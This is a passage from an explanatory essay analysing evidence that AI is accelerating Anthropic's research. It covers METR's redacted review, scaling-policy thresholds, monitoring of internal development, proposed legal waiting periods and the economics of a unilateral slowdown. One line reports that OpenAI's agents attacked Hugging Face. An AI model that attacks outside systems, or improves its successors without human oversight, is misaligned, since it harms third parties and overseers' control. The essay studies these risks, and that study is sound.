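McCandlish defended the redactions on the day of publication, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

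His argument is strong for details of method but much weaker for totals. If a rival learned that a particular way of using agents had doubled the efficiency of a stage of training, it could copy the method within weeks. A rival that learns only that Anthropic's methods are improving 1.9 times as fast still doesn't know how to match that rate. Some of METR's evidence may be impossible to reduce to totals without losing what made it informative, but outsiders can't tell how much. They also can't tell which cuts were for safety and which were to protect the business, since both motives would lead Anthropic to hide much of the same material.

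The commentator Markus Brinsa objects that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much a private version can differ from a public one. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled its research speed. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2x, and the company thought the overall speedup might already have passed 2x. The two versions are consistent, but the public one gives a more reassuring impression.

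Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not have allowed the review without them. He also thinks METR is implying that its redacted case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative. But that evidence still left METR's team divided, so readers should not raise their estimate above 2 on the assumption that the redacted material would support a higher one.

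METR's verdict still gives the public some evidence, because METR had little to gain from exaggerating and anyone at Anthropic who thought it had misread the data could have said so. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had disliked the result, but fast progress appeals to investors, and Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks later.

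### The findings beside Amodei's claim

METR's review is the best available test of what Amodei wrote in September, although METR began the review a month before he published and did not design it to test his claim.

| Part of the claim | Amodei in September | METR in November | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | AI is advancing faster | Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks | Yes, for Anthropic |
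| Size | "Drastically" | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 | Reasonable at 2, an exaggeration at 1.3 |
| Date | "Roughly this summer" | Faster on average since October 2025 | No |
| Cause | Mainly AI's growing ability to build AI | AI caused a majority, perhaps 80 per cent | Tentatively, for Anthropic |
| Place | The industry | 1.4 times with all developers' models | Partly |

METR's confirmation is only partly independent, because METR and Amodei both drew on Anthropic's data. METR's analysis makes it much less likely that Amodei misread those data or invented the acceleration, but it does less to rule out a fault in the data themselves.

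The date is the hardest part to reconcile because METR's 1.9 is an average for the year from October 2025, and two quite different histories could produce a similar average.

In one possible history, progress jumped to about twice its old speed in late 2025 and stayed there, so nothing special happened in the summer of 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the late-2025 jump. If AI now accounts for 80 per cent of the same acceleration, the effect of the other causes must have faded, which is possible if they were one-off improvements.

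In the other case, progress kept speeding up. Suppose that in late 2025 AI and the other causes each added 20 per cent to the old rate, so progress was 1.4 times as fast as before. If the other causes still add 20 per cent and AI now adds 80 per cent, progress is twice as fast as at the old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR guesses. Someone inside the company might then have noticed the change only in the summer, once it was large.

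Some evidence favours the second history. METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. The estimated speed-up also rose as newer models were included. Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7, and METR gave 1.9 with the newest models included.

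If progress ran at 1.7 times the old rate over the nine months to July and 1.9 times over the full year to October, a rough calculation puts the final three months at about 2.5 times the old rate. But at an old rate of 15 points a year, the difference between 1.7 and 2.5 times is only 3 points over three months. With the 2-point errors assumed in the earlier example, two readings can easily differ by that much by chance.

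So a reader who doubted in September that Anthropic had sped up should now be fairly sure that it did, but only slightly more confident that the change came in the summer.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its policy. The most useful data in such a report would be the AECI score of every model since 2023 and the date each model's training ended. Outsiders could then calculate the acceleration from any baseline and see whether the rate of progress changed again in the summer, while rivals would learn nothing about how Anthropic had made that progress.

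## Rules that tie a measured rate of progress to a duty to act

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but the estimate doesn't settle how anyone should respond. In September Amodei relied on judgement, writing that he had "become convinced" over a few months that developers had to slow down. A company can instead decide in advance what action it will take if a chosen measure passes a set number.

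Setting a rule in advance helps because the people who have to act on a result often have reasons to explain it away. When an estimate of 1.9 arrives, the company may have a model ready to train and a rival about to release one. If it decides only then how fast is too fast, it will be tempted to pick a number above 1.9. With a rule, outsiders can also check whether the company did what it promised, and security staff know what to have ready. But whoever writes the rule has to guess which measure will matter, and if they guess wrong, the rule may trigger needless work or never trigger at all.

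### Level, rate and surprise as triggers

A level rule requires action once a model can do a specific thing, such as run a cyberattack unaided. It is the easiest kind of rule to justify, because the ability itself is dangerous. But it needs a safety margin, and a fixed margin gives less warning when progress speeds up. In the earlier example, the developer's 11-point margin lasted nine months at the old speed, but it lasts less than five months at 28.5 points a year.

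A rate rule measures how much progress has sped up, not how close models are to a dangerous level, so a doubling triggers the same duty whether that level is 5 points away or 50. Suppose the rate of progress doubles in 2026 and stays at the new speed. A rule that compares each year with the one before would trigger in 2026 but switch off in 2027, although models would still be improving twice as fast as when the safety teams made their plans. Comparing each year with a fixed period before the speedup avoids this.

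A surprise rule would require action when results come out above a forecast's stated range. It could catch developments that nobody thought to write a rule about, but a developer that always forecasts very fast progress would never have to act. Anthropic, for example, predicted powerful AI by early 2027, so results might never exceed its own forecasts. The forecasts would therefore have to come from outside the developer.

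In principle, the best trigger combines the level of capability with its rate of growth. The developer divides the distance to the dangerous level by the rate of growth to get the months left, and acts if the safeguards will take longer than that. In the earlier example, it would have to act at the new speed but not at the old one. But nobody has a good estimate of the distance, which is probably why developers use simpler triggers.

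### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, includes a test of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". To meet it, AI would have to be able to double the rate of progress from that period.

Readers noticed that the threshold could mean a doubling of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) specified in version 3.1 that it means progress in aggregate capabilities. The company says this did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the choice mattered because a month earlier its research staff had given a median estimate that AI made them four times as productive. If the threshold had been about productivity, Anthropic would have had to argue that its own staff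 were badly wrong to deny that it had been met. Capabilities are still the better measure, because a large productivity gain for individuals can produce a much smaller gain for the company.

The requirement that AI cause the doubling excludes progress that comes from buying more chips or hiring more staff. That makes sense if the worry is recursive self-improvement, but less sense if the worry is that safety work will fall behind. In the example, when progress runs at 28.5 points a year, the safeguards are 2.7 months late whatever caused the growth.

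A test of two years' progress in one also implies that the speed-up must last. Suppose the true acceleration is 1.7 times and the company estimates it every quarter, with a standard error of 0.3. Each estimate has a 16 per cent chance of exceeding 2, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 50 per cent. Requiring two estimates in a row above 2 cuts this to about 7 per cent. But if the true figure is 2.3, the company has to wait at least another quarter for confirmation, during which an index that used to rise by 15 points a year gains nearly nine points.

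Earlier versions of the policy used a different measure. In 2024 Anthropic set a threshold that a model could cross either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The company split this into two thresholds in March 2025. That year's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined the acceleration in terms of effective computing power, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, two years of progress in one year would mean roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35 = 1,225).

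Crossing the current threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its own AI development. Version 3.0 dropped an earlier promise to pause in some circumstances, though version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to do so.

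Anthropic can change even the duties that remain at any time, so Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks its most important parts are the regular risk reports, the published roadmap of safety work, and the points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a big advance. The trust is a group of independent trustees who help choose the board.

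### Two names for what is probably one test

In its November review of the August risk report, METR wrote that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. In a post that Zvi quotes, she called this the "dramatic acceleration" threshold and wrote that it seemed to have "already" been crossed.

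METR and Cotra very probably meant the same test. METR was checking Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Cotra drew on METR's findings and on Anthropic's policy, which uses that doubling as its test for acceleration. "Early warning" suits this threshold because AI can cross it well before it automates research completely. The wording is confusing because in 2024 the policy also used "dramatic acceleration" for the older test, which was based on effective computing power.

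METR and Cotra differ more in their conclusions than in their terms. METR said it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line as of July. Cotra, writing in November after Anthropic had trained further models, thought it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it. Both could be right if Anthropic crossed the line between July and November.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. Its first version, in 2023, warned that a burst of progress from a self-improving model "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The April 2025 version set two thresholds for this risk, High and Critical.

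| | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI, High (2025) | OpenAI, Critical (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI doubles the rate of progress in capabilities | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time |
| Compared with | 2018–2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Main duty | Protect models from theft and monitor development | Strengthen security | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

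OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much AI helps individuals, which is the reading that Anthropic rejected. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September sounds a lot like the assistant described in the threshold, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the two match. The Critical threshold depends partly on the rate of progress, and the faster progress has to last for several months. It requires much more of OpenAI than Anthropic's threshold requires of Anthropic, but it triggers much later.

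In the worked example, a doubling means progress of 30 points a year, which would reach the dangerous level in six months. A fivefold speed-up means 75 points a year and would reach it in less than two and a half months. The safeguards take nine months, so a developer that waited for either threshold before starting on them would finish too late. They would be ready in time only if progress were no faster than 20 points a year, or 1.33 times the old rate. That limit depends on the distance to the dangerous level. Still, a threshold for acceleration should be based on an estimate of how long the safeguards take, and two and five seem to have been chosen because they are round numbers.

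### The estimates that approached two

In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the older threshold for automating entry-level research. It said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In its first risk report, published that month, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

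METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low because later evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model could not automate research in important fields. From the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and had counted one missing answer, 6 per cent of the total, as a "no".

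METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. An early warning threshold is meant to catch such an acceleration, and over the following months this possibility became the main issue.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report, public version | Research significantly faster because of AI, but less than 2 times |
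| 14 August | Risk report, private version | Just under 2 times, possibly more |
| Late September | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |

The table doesn't show one quantity changing over time, so the drop from nearly 2 to 1.5 and the later rise are not evidence of a slowdown in August. As Benzinga describes it, the August figure compares the speed of Anthropic's research with how fast it would go without AI. METR's figure compares the growth of the models' scores with their growth in an earlier period, whatever the cause. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 also came from including newer models.

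Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since February. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of the company's best tests. Those tests can no longer show that a model is safely below a threshold, so Anthropic had to rely more on estimates of speed, which are less precise.

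The public and private versions of that report differ most on how close the estimate was to the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate of just under 2 was more likely to be too high than too low. But when METR worked through the private figures, it got 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

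METR was right about that. The public statement was accurate, but no method in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily think the estimate was 1.3. A sharp threshold encourages such wording because being just below it has different consequences from being just above it. A developer could avoid the problem by publishing its central estimate, the range around it and the probability that it has crossed the threshold.

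### How much of the acceleration counts

METR's figure of 1.9 includes acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic's threshold of 2 applies only to acceleration caused by AI. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, as METR guesses, its own factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Even if AI caused the entire increase, its factor would be 1.9, which is still below the threshold.

At the upper end of METR's interval, where the total is 2.8, the same calculation puts AI's factor above 2, at 1 + 0.8 × 1.8, or about 2.4. With an 80 per cent share, AI's factor reaches 2 when the total reaches 2.25. Treating METR's interval as a lopsided bell curve around 1.9 gives roughly a 20 per cent chance that the total is at least that high. If METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80 per cent range, the chance is about 30 per cent. Both estimates assume the 80 per cent share is right, though Anthropic's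 own staff had no consensus on it, according to Brinsa.

This calculation uses METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's period is 2018 to 2024. Progress was probably slower in the policy's period, judging by how time horizons grew. The next table uses a hypothetical capability index that rose by 10 points a year in the policy's period and 15 in METR's, and now rises by 28.5. The yearly rise is therefore 13.5 points larger now than in METR's period, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that difference, or 10.8 points a year.

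| Comparison | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Today's rate with METR's period | 28.5 / 15 | 1.9 |
| METR's period, with only AI's part added | (15 + 10.8) / 15 | 1.7 |
| Today's rate with today's rate minus AI's part | 28.5 / 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Today's rate with the policy's period | 28.5 / 10 | 2.9 |
| The policy's period, with only AI's part added | (10 + 10.8) / 10 | 2.1 |

The same facts give 1.6, 1.7 or 2.1 for AI's contribution, and only 2.1 is above the threshold. The calculation behind 2.1 is also arguably the closest to the policy's wording, since it tests whether AI adds a year's worth of 2018–2024 progress to every year. Measuring against the slower early period is one way to reach Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

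The long baseline is hard to measure, though. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, could hardly attempt any benchmark in use today, so there is no reliable way to place it on the same scale as a 2026 model. Anthropic could make its rule much easier to apply by stating the old rate in points per year on a named index and giving the formula for AI's share. It would also have to fix in advance what it assumes about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from varying that assumption, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

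### Who should bear the doubt

If the chance that Anthropic has crossed its threshold is 20 or 30 per cent, whether it must act depends on how much certainty the rule requires. It would not have to act under a rule that applies only when a crossing is more likely than not, but it would already have to act under one that applies unless the company can rule out a crossing with 90 per cent confidence.

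The choice should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose C is the harm from acting when the threshold has not been crossed, L is the harm from failing to act when it has, and p is the probability that it has. Acting is better on average when p is greater than C / (C + L). At a probability of 20 per cent, the company should act if missing a crossing would be more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and at 30 per cent, if it would be more than about 2.3 times as bad.

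The duties in Anthropic's policy seem to meet that condition easily. The company will need better security and monitoring soon in any case, so a false alarm means doing the work some months early, but a thief who copies a model can keep it for good. Anthropic should therefore treat the threshold as crossed until it can show otherwise. This argument is weaker for a duty to halt training, because halting costs far more. A sensible rule could require security work when a crossing is plausible and restrict training only when it is likely.

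Anthropic has already acted once as if doubt about a threshold were enough to create a duty. It judged that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were below the older threshold but found it hard to rule out that they had reached it. It therefore committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, instead of relying on its judgement alone.

It also matters who decides whether a threshold has been crossed, and under the policy Anthropic does. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not request one in August. METR reviewed the section on automated research at Anthropic's invitation. Mowshowitz also expects developers to rewrite a threshold once a model has technically crossed it, and argues that they should honour the original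 anyway. Anthropic has reworded this threshold several times since 2024. Some changes made it clearer, but it would be easier to trust if changes applied only to later models.

An outside judgement can also arrive late. METR's judgement about the models of 15 July appeared 16 weeks later. An index rising 28.5 points a year gains nearly nine points in that time, more than half the distance to the dangerous level in the example.

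### Amodei's proposed speed limit

On 30 November Amodei proposed rules for a US law that would not rely on companies' own policies. Two of his five principles concern speed. One would set a limit intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the other would pace frontier AI development more generally.

Amodei's speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. The rule is meant to separate mundane uses of AI in building AI from dangerous ones. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei explains that developers have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human understanding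 or involvement.

To enforce the speed limit, a regulator would have to decide whether a new model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, and then check what the developer used it for. Nobody would have to estimate an acceleration factor, choose a baseline or work out how much of the progress AI had caused. That is a big advantage over Anthropic's current threshold, where the answer depends heavily on the method.

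The wait also becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. Suppose a developer needs each generation of models to build the next, and no other research happens during a 60-day wait. A four-month generation then takes six months, or 50 per cent longer, while a one-month generation takes three months, or three times as long. The wait applies only to work on capabilities, so the developer can use its best model for safety research in the meantime, which is one way to speed up safety work relative to capabilities. But some work serves both, such as code that makes training more efficient, which helps a safety team run more experiments and another team build a stronger model.

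The law's effect depends on what counts as "significantly greater". A company could split a six-point improvement into three two-point improvements and call each one minor. The law could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed the wait, so that small improvements add up. Even then, if each index score has a standard error of 2 points, as in the earlier example, a regulator could not reliably tell a three-point improvement from no improvement.

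The second principle, pacing the frontier, is closer to a level rule. As Lifland describes Amodei's position, the government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved correspondingly. It would therefore measure capability and the quality of the safeguards, and limit training and use, including use inside the company. This addresses the gap between capabilities and safety directly, and it lets a developer go as fast as its safeguards allow. But a regulator has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is much harder than counting days.

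### What Lifland and Mowshowitz object to

Lifland doubts that anyone can make that judgement reliably yet. He expects disputes over which models to block because the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but he still wants the government to have the power to block them. He would prefer to control the pace of progress by capping the computing power that developers use for AI research. Regulators can count chips and hours of use more easily than they can judge an argument that a model is safe. But a cap would not stop progress, because researchers could keep finding ways to learn more from the same amount of computing, and AI might help them.

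He likes the waiting period but thinks 60 to 90 days is too short. In his modelling, a wait of that length would delay the automation of AI research by two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement, not just to significantly more capable models.

A simpler calculation gives a much longer delay. Häggström supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will follow before AI reaches a decisive level. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. That total assumes research stops during each wait, but developers would continue it with their older models, which would already be very good at research. This helps explain why Lifland's figures are so much lower.

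Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, so six of them total 84 days, even assuming research stops. Reviewing the February policy, Mowshowitz wrote that he would be surprised if Anthropic should not try very hard to do at least what it says every developer should have to do. The 14-day wait falls well short of that standard, at less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants in law. Lifland is less critical, calling the wait "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising the technique before it matters more.

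In his December response, Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push other companies to match them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's presence at the frontier also pushes those companies to build more powerful AI, and that the standard it sets for them is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law modelled on Anthropic's current practice would require too little.

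He does agree with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should be free to demand more, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. The last point matters for any rule that sets a number. If waiting 60 days were a complete legal defence, a developer still unsure about its model on day 61 would have less reason to keep waiting.

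## Slowing down when competitors do not

The laws Amodei proposes would bind every American developer, but Congress has not passed them. Until it does, each company has to decide whether to slow down while its rivals carry on. It might slow down to make its own models safer, to delay dangerous AI worldwide, or to persuade other developers to slow down too. A company can make its own models safer whatever its rivals do, but how long it can delay dangerous AI depends on how far ahead of them it is.

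### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of its closest rival and slows to a fraction f of its former pace, while the rival does not slow down. The leader loses 1 − f months of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after L / (1 − f) months. At that point, whatever the value of f, the best model in the world is L months behind where it would have been if the leader had kept going at full speed.

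| Leader's pace, with a four-month lead | Months until the rival catches up | Delay at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the old pace | 13.3 | 4 months |
| 50% | 8 | 4 months |
| Complete stop | 4 | 4 months |

In the earlier example, growth of 28.5 points a year would reach the dangerous level in 6.3 months, but the safeguards would take nine. If the leader slowed to 70 per cent of its pace, it would reach that level in nine months, when its safeguards would be ready. A rival four months behind that did not slow down would get there after 10.3 months, so the leader would still be ahead. If the leader were only two months ahead, the rival would get there first, after 8.3 months, and people would be exposed to the rival's model even though the leader's was safe.

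Amodei gave rough values for L on 30 November. According to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he put the usual gap between American developers at a few months or less, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. One American company can therefore delay for a few months at most before a competitor catches up. If all of them slowed down together, they could delay for at most six to 12 months, because their closest competitors would then be Chinese.

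### What faster progress does to the lead

If the whole industry speeds up, the same lead lasts less time. A five-point lead on a capability index lasts four months when everyone improves by 15 points a year, but about two months at 28.5 points a year. If Amodei is right that this is happening, each company has more reason to want a slowdown but is less able to bring one about alone.

If only the leader has sped up, it can slow down much more. A leader gaining 28.5 points a year could slow to 20, the speed at which the safeguards in the example are ready just in time, and keep its full lead over a rival that also gains 20. METR's estimates of 1.9 times for Anthropic and 1.4 times for all developers might suggest that Anthropic is in this position, but part of the difference may come from Anthropic catching up after a slow start. Before slowing down alone, a developer needs to know its rivals'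 current speed as well as its own.

### Spillovers, copying and faster rivals

The simple calculation treats the rival's pace as constant, but rivals learn from the leader's products, publications and former employees, so they may slow down when the leader does. If a share c of the rival's pace depends on the leader's, the total delay grows from L to L / (1 − c). A rival may also speed up, for example by using more AI in its own research. The next table shows what happens when a leader with a four-month lead halves its pace.

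| Situation | Months until the rival catches up | Delay at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's pace does not change | 8 | 4 months |
| A quarter of the rival's pace depends on the leader's | 10.7 | 5.3 months |
| Rival speeds up by a quarter | 5.3 | 2.7 months |
| Rival copies enough to halve the lead at the start | 4 | 2 months |

If the rival has sped up, the delay also shrinks after the rival catches up, because the rival then advances faster than the old leader would have.

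Copying matters most with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts US computing power at about ten times China's, a lead worth one to two years of progress. The US lead in models is shorter, which Anthropic blames on smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and the systematic copying of American models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*. The copying works by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

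If distillation is as important as Anthropic believes, it shortens the American lead but also ties Chinese progress to American progress. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing US companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from. If the US lead were nine months and half of China's pace depended on America's, American developers could delay dangerous AI by 18 months instead of nine. Nobody has measured how much of China's pace depends on America's. *America First* cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech to argue that a US slowdown would probably slow openly available models elsewhere, but admits that this is speculation.

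### The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise in its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

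The new policy argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly.

The calculation above supports part of this argument, since a developer with no lead cannot delay the frontier by pausing, though it can still avoid adding a second dangerous model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's model and Anthropic's each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 19 per cent if both companies go ahead and 10 per cent if Anthropic pauses.

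Anthropic could reply that its model would be safer than that, and that its research makes other companies' models safer too. If its model carried a 3 per cent risk, Anthropic's presence would have to cut the rival's risk from 10 to about 7 per cent to keep the total risk from rising. The main disagreement is whether Anthropic has that much influence on its rivals, and the policy change did not settle it.

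Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he worried about replacing fixed limits with more gradual judgements, because danger could then build up without any single moment setting off an alarm. The condition about a lead also lets every top developer keep going when they are only a few months apart, because each can say that its lead is too small to justify a pause.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay to training. Stopping all progress for six weeks would use up about a third of a four-month lead, but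 Anthropic's research continues, so the delay should use up less of the lead than that.

### Whether rivals would follow

Amodei's main argument for acting first is what he calls a "race to the top". His November essay describes how this works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

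OpenAI's promise to accept embedded evaluators, made the same day Amodei announced his, fits this account. It is weak evidence that rivals would also match a slowdown, because a company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by falling behind.

OpenAI has also slowed down without waiting for others. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. This happened soon after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it shows that an accident can make a company slow down. It doesn't show that a competitor's example can, because it came a month before Amodei's essay.

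Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Critics contrasted these releases with Anthropic's delay, but Google had finished the models before Anthropic announced the delay. Google's releases over the next few months will be a better test of whether it slows down too. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, which may make other companies less afraid to delay their own models.

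Whether rivals would also slow down depends on why they are racing. A company that races only because it fears being left behind would slow down once it could see others doing so, but one that wants to win would use the opportunity to catch up. The employees' letter in July mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which suggests that at least some people inside the companies think fear is a large part of why they race.

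### Proposals to slow down together

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. But he saw room for a modest slowdown if export controls held those countries back and gave democracies some spare time. That is still the basis of his plan. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if China led, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

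Amodei therefore wants to lengthen America's lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He believes such measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. His plan depends on these measures working, because the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain is longer than American companies' current lead of six to 12 months.

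Bauschard, who teaches debate, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and engineers to build drones. Bauschard also warns that if the American lead grows, Beijing might conclude that it is running out of time and act sooner, for example against Taiwan.

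Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the opposite order. They favor pausing first, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then seeking an international deal. They would support resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

They differ from Amodei mainly over how long safety work will take. If the safeguards in the example take five years, even a 12-month lead is far too short. China would reach the dangerous level after about a year and a half, so only a deal that includes China would be enough. If the safeguards take only nine months, American companies could manage without such a deal.

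### Opposition to a slowdown

President Trump has said that calls for his administration to slow AI down are part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US, and has dismissed the prospect of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. His point about China is an argument against slowing down by more than the American lead. Of his two objections, only the denial of the danger would also rule out a shorter slowdown.

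Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against Amodei's approach well before the September essay. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that developing AI safely means doing it in the open. He has also opposed strict export controls, arguing that they encourage China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia would lose sales under export controls, and probably under a slowdown too, but Huang could still be right about how China would respond.

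Mark Zuckerberg has implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. Developers wouldn't need an agreement to slow down if each of them delayed its models whenever it should, but the companies that most need to delay a model may be the least willing to.

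Others worry about who would control a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to Amodei's November plan because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

American competition law lets a company slow down on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, applies only to agreements, and only to those that restrain trade unreasonably. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat a "naked" agreement to fix prices or restrict output as illegal without examining its effects. When a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

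An agreement simply to improve models more slowly could count as a restriction on output, and the firm thinks safety arguments would then probably not make it lawful. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research jointly and each set its own timetable.

A safety justification may not help much under the rule of reason either. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court answered that the law assumes competition is good, and that only Congress can make an exception. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) brings up a European precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The carmakers held back a technology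 that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back one that might harm it, but both kinds of agreement limit technical progress.

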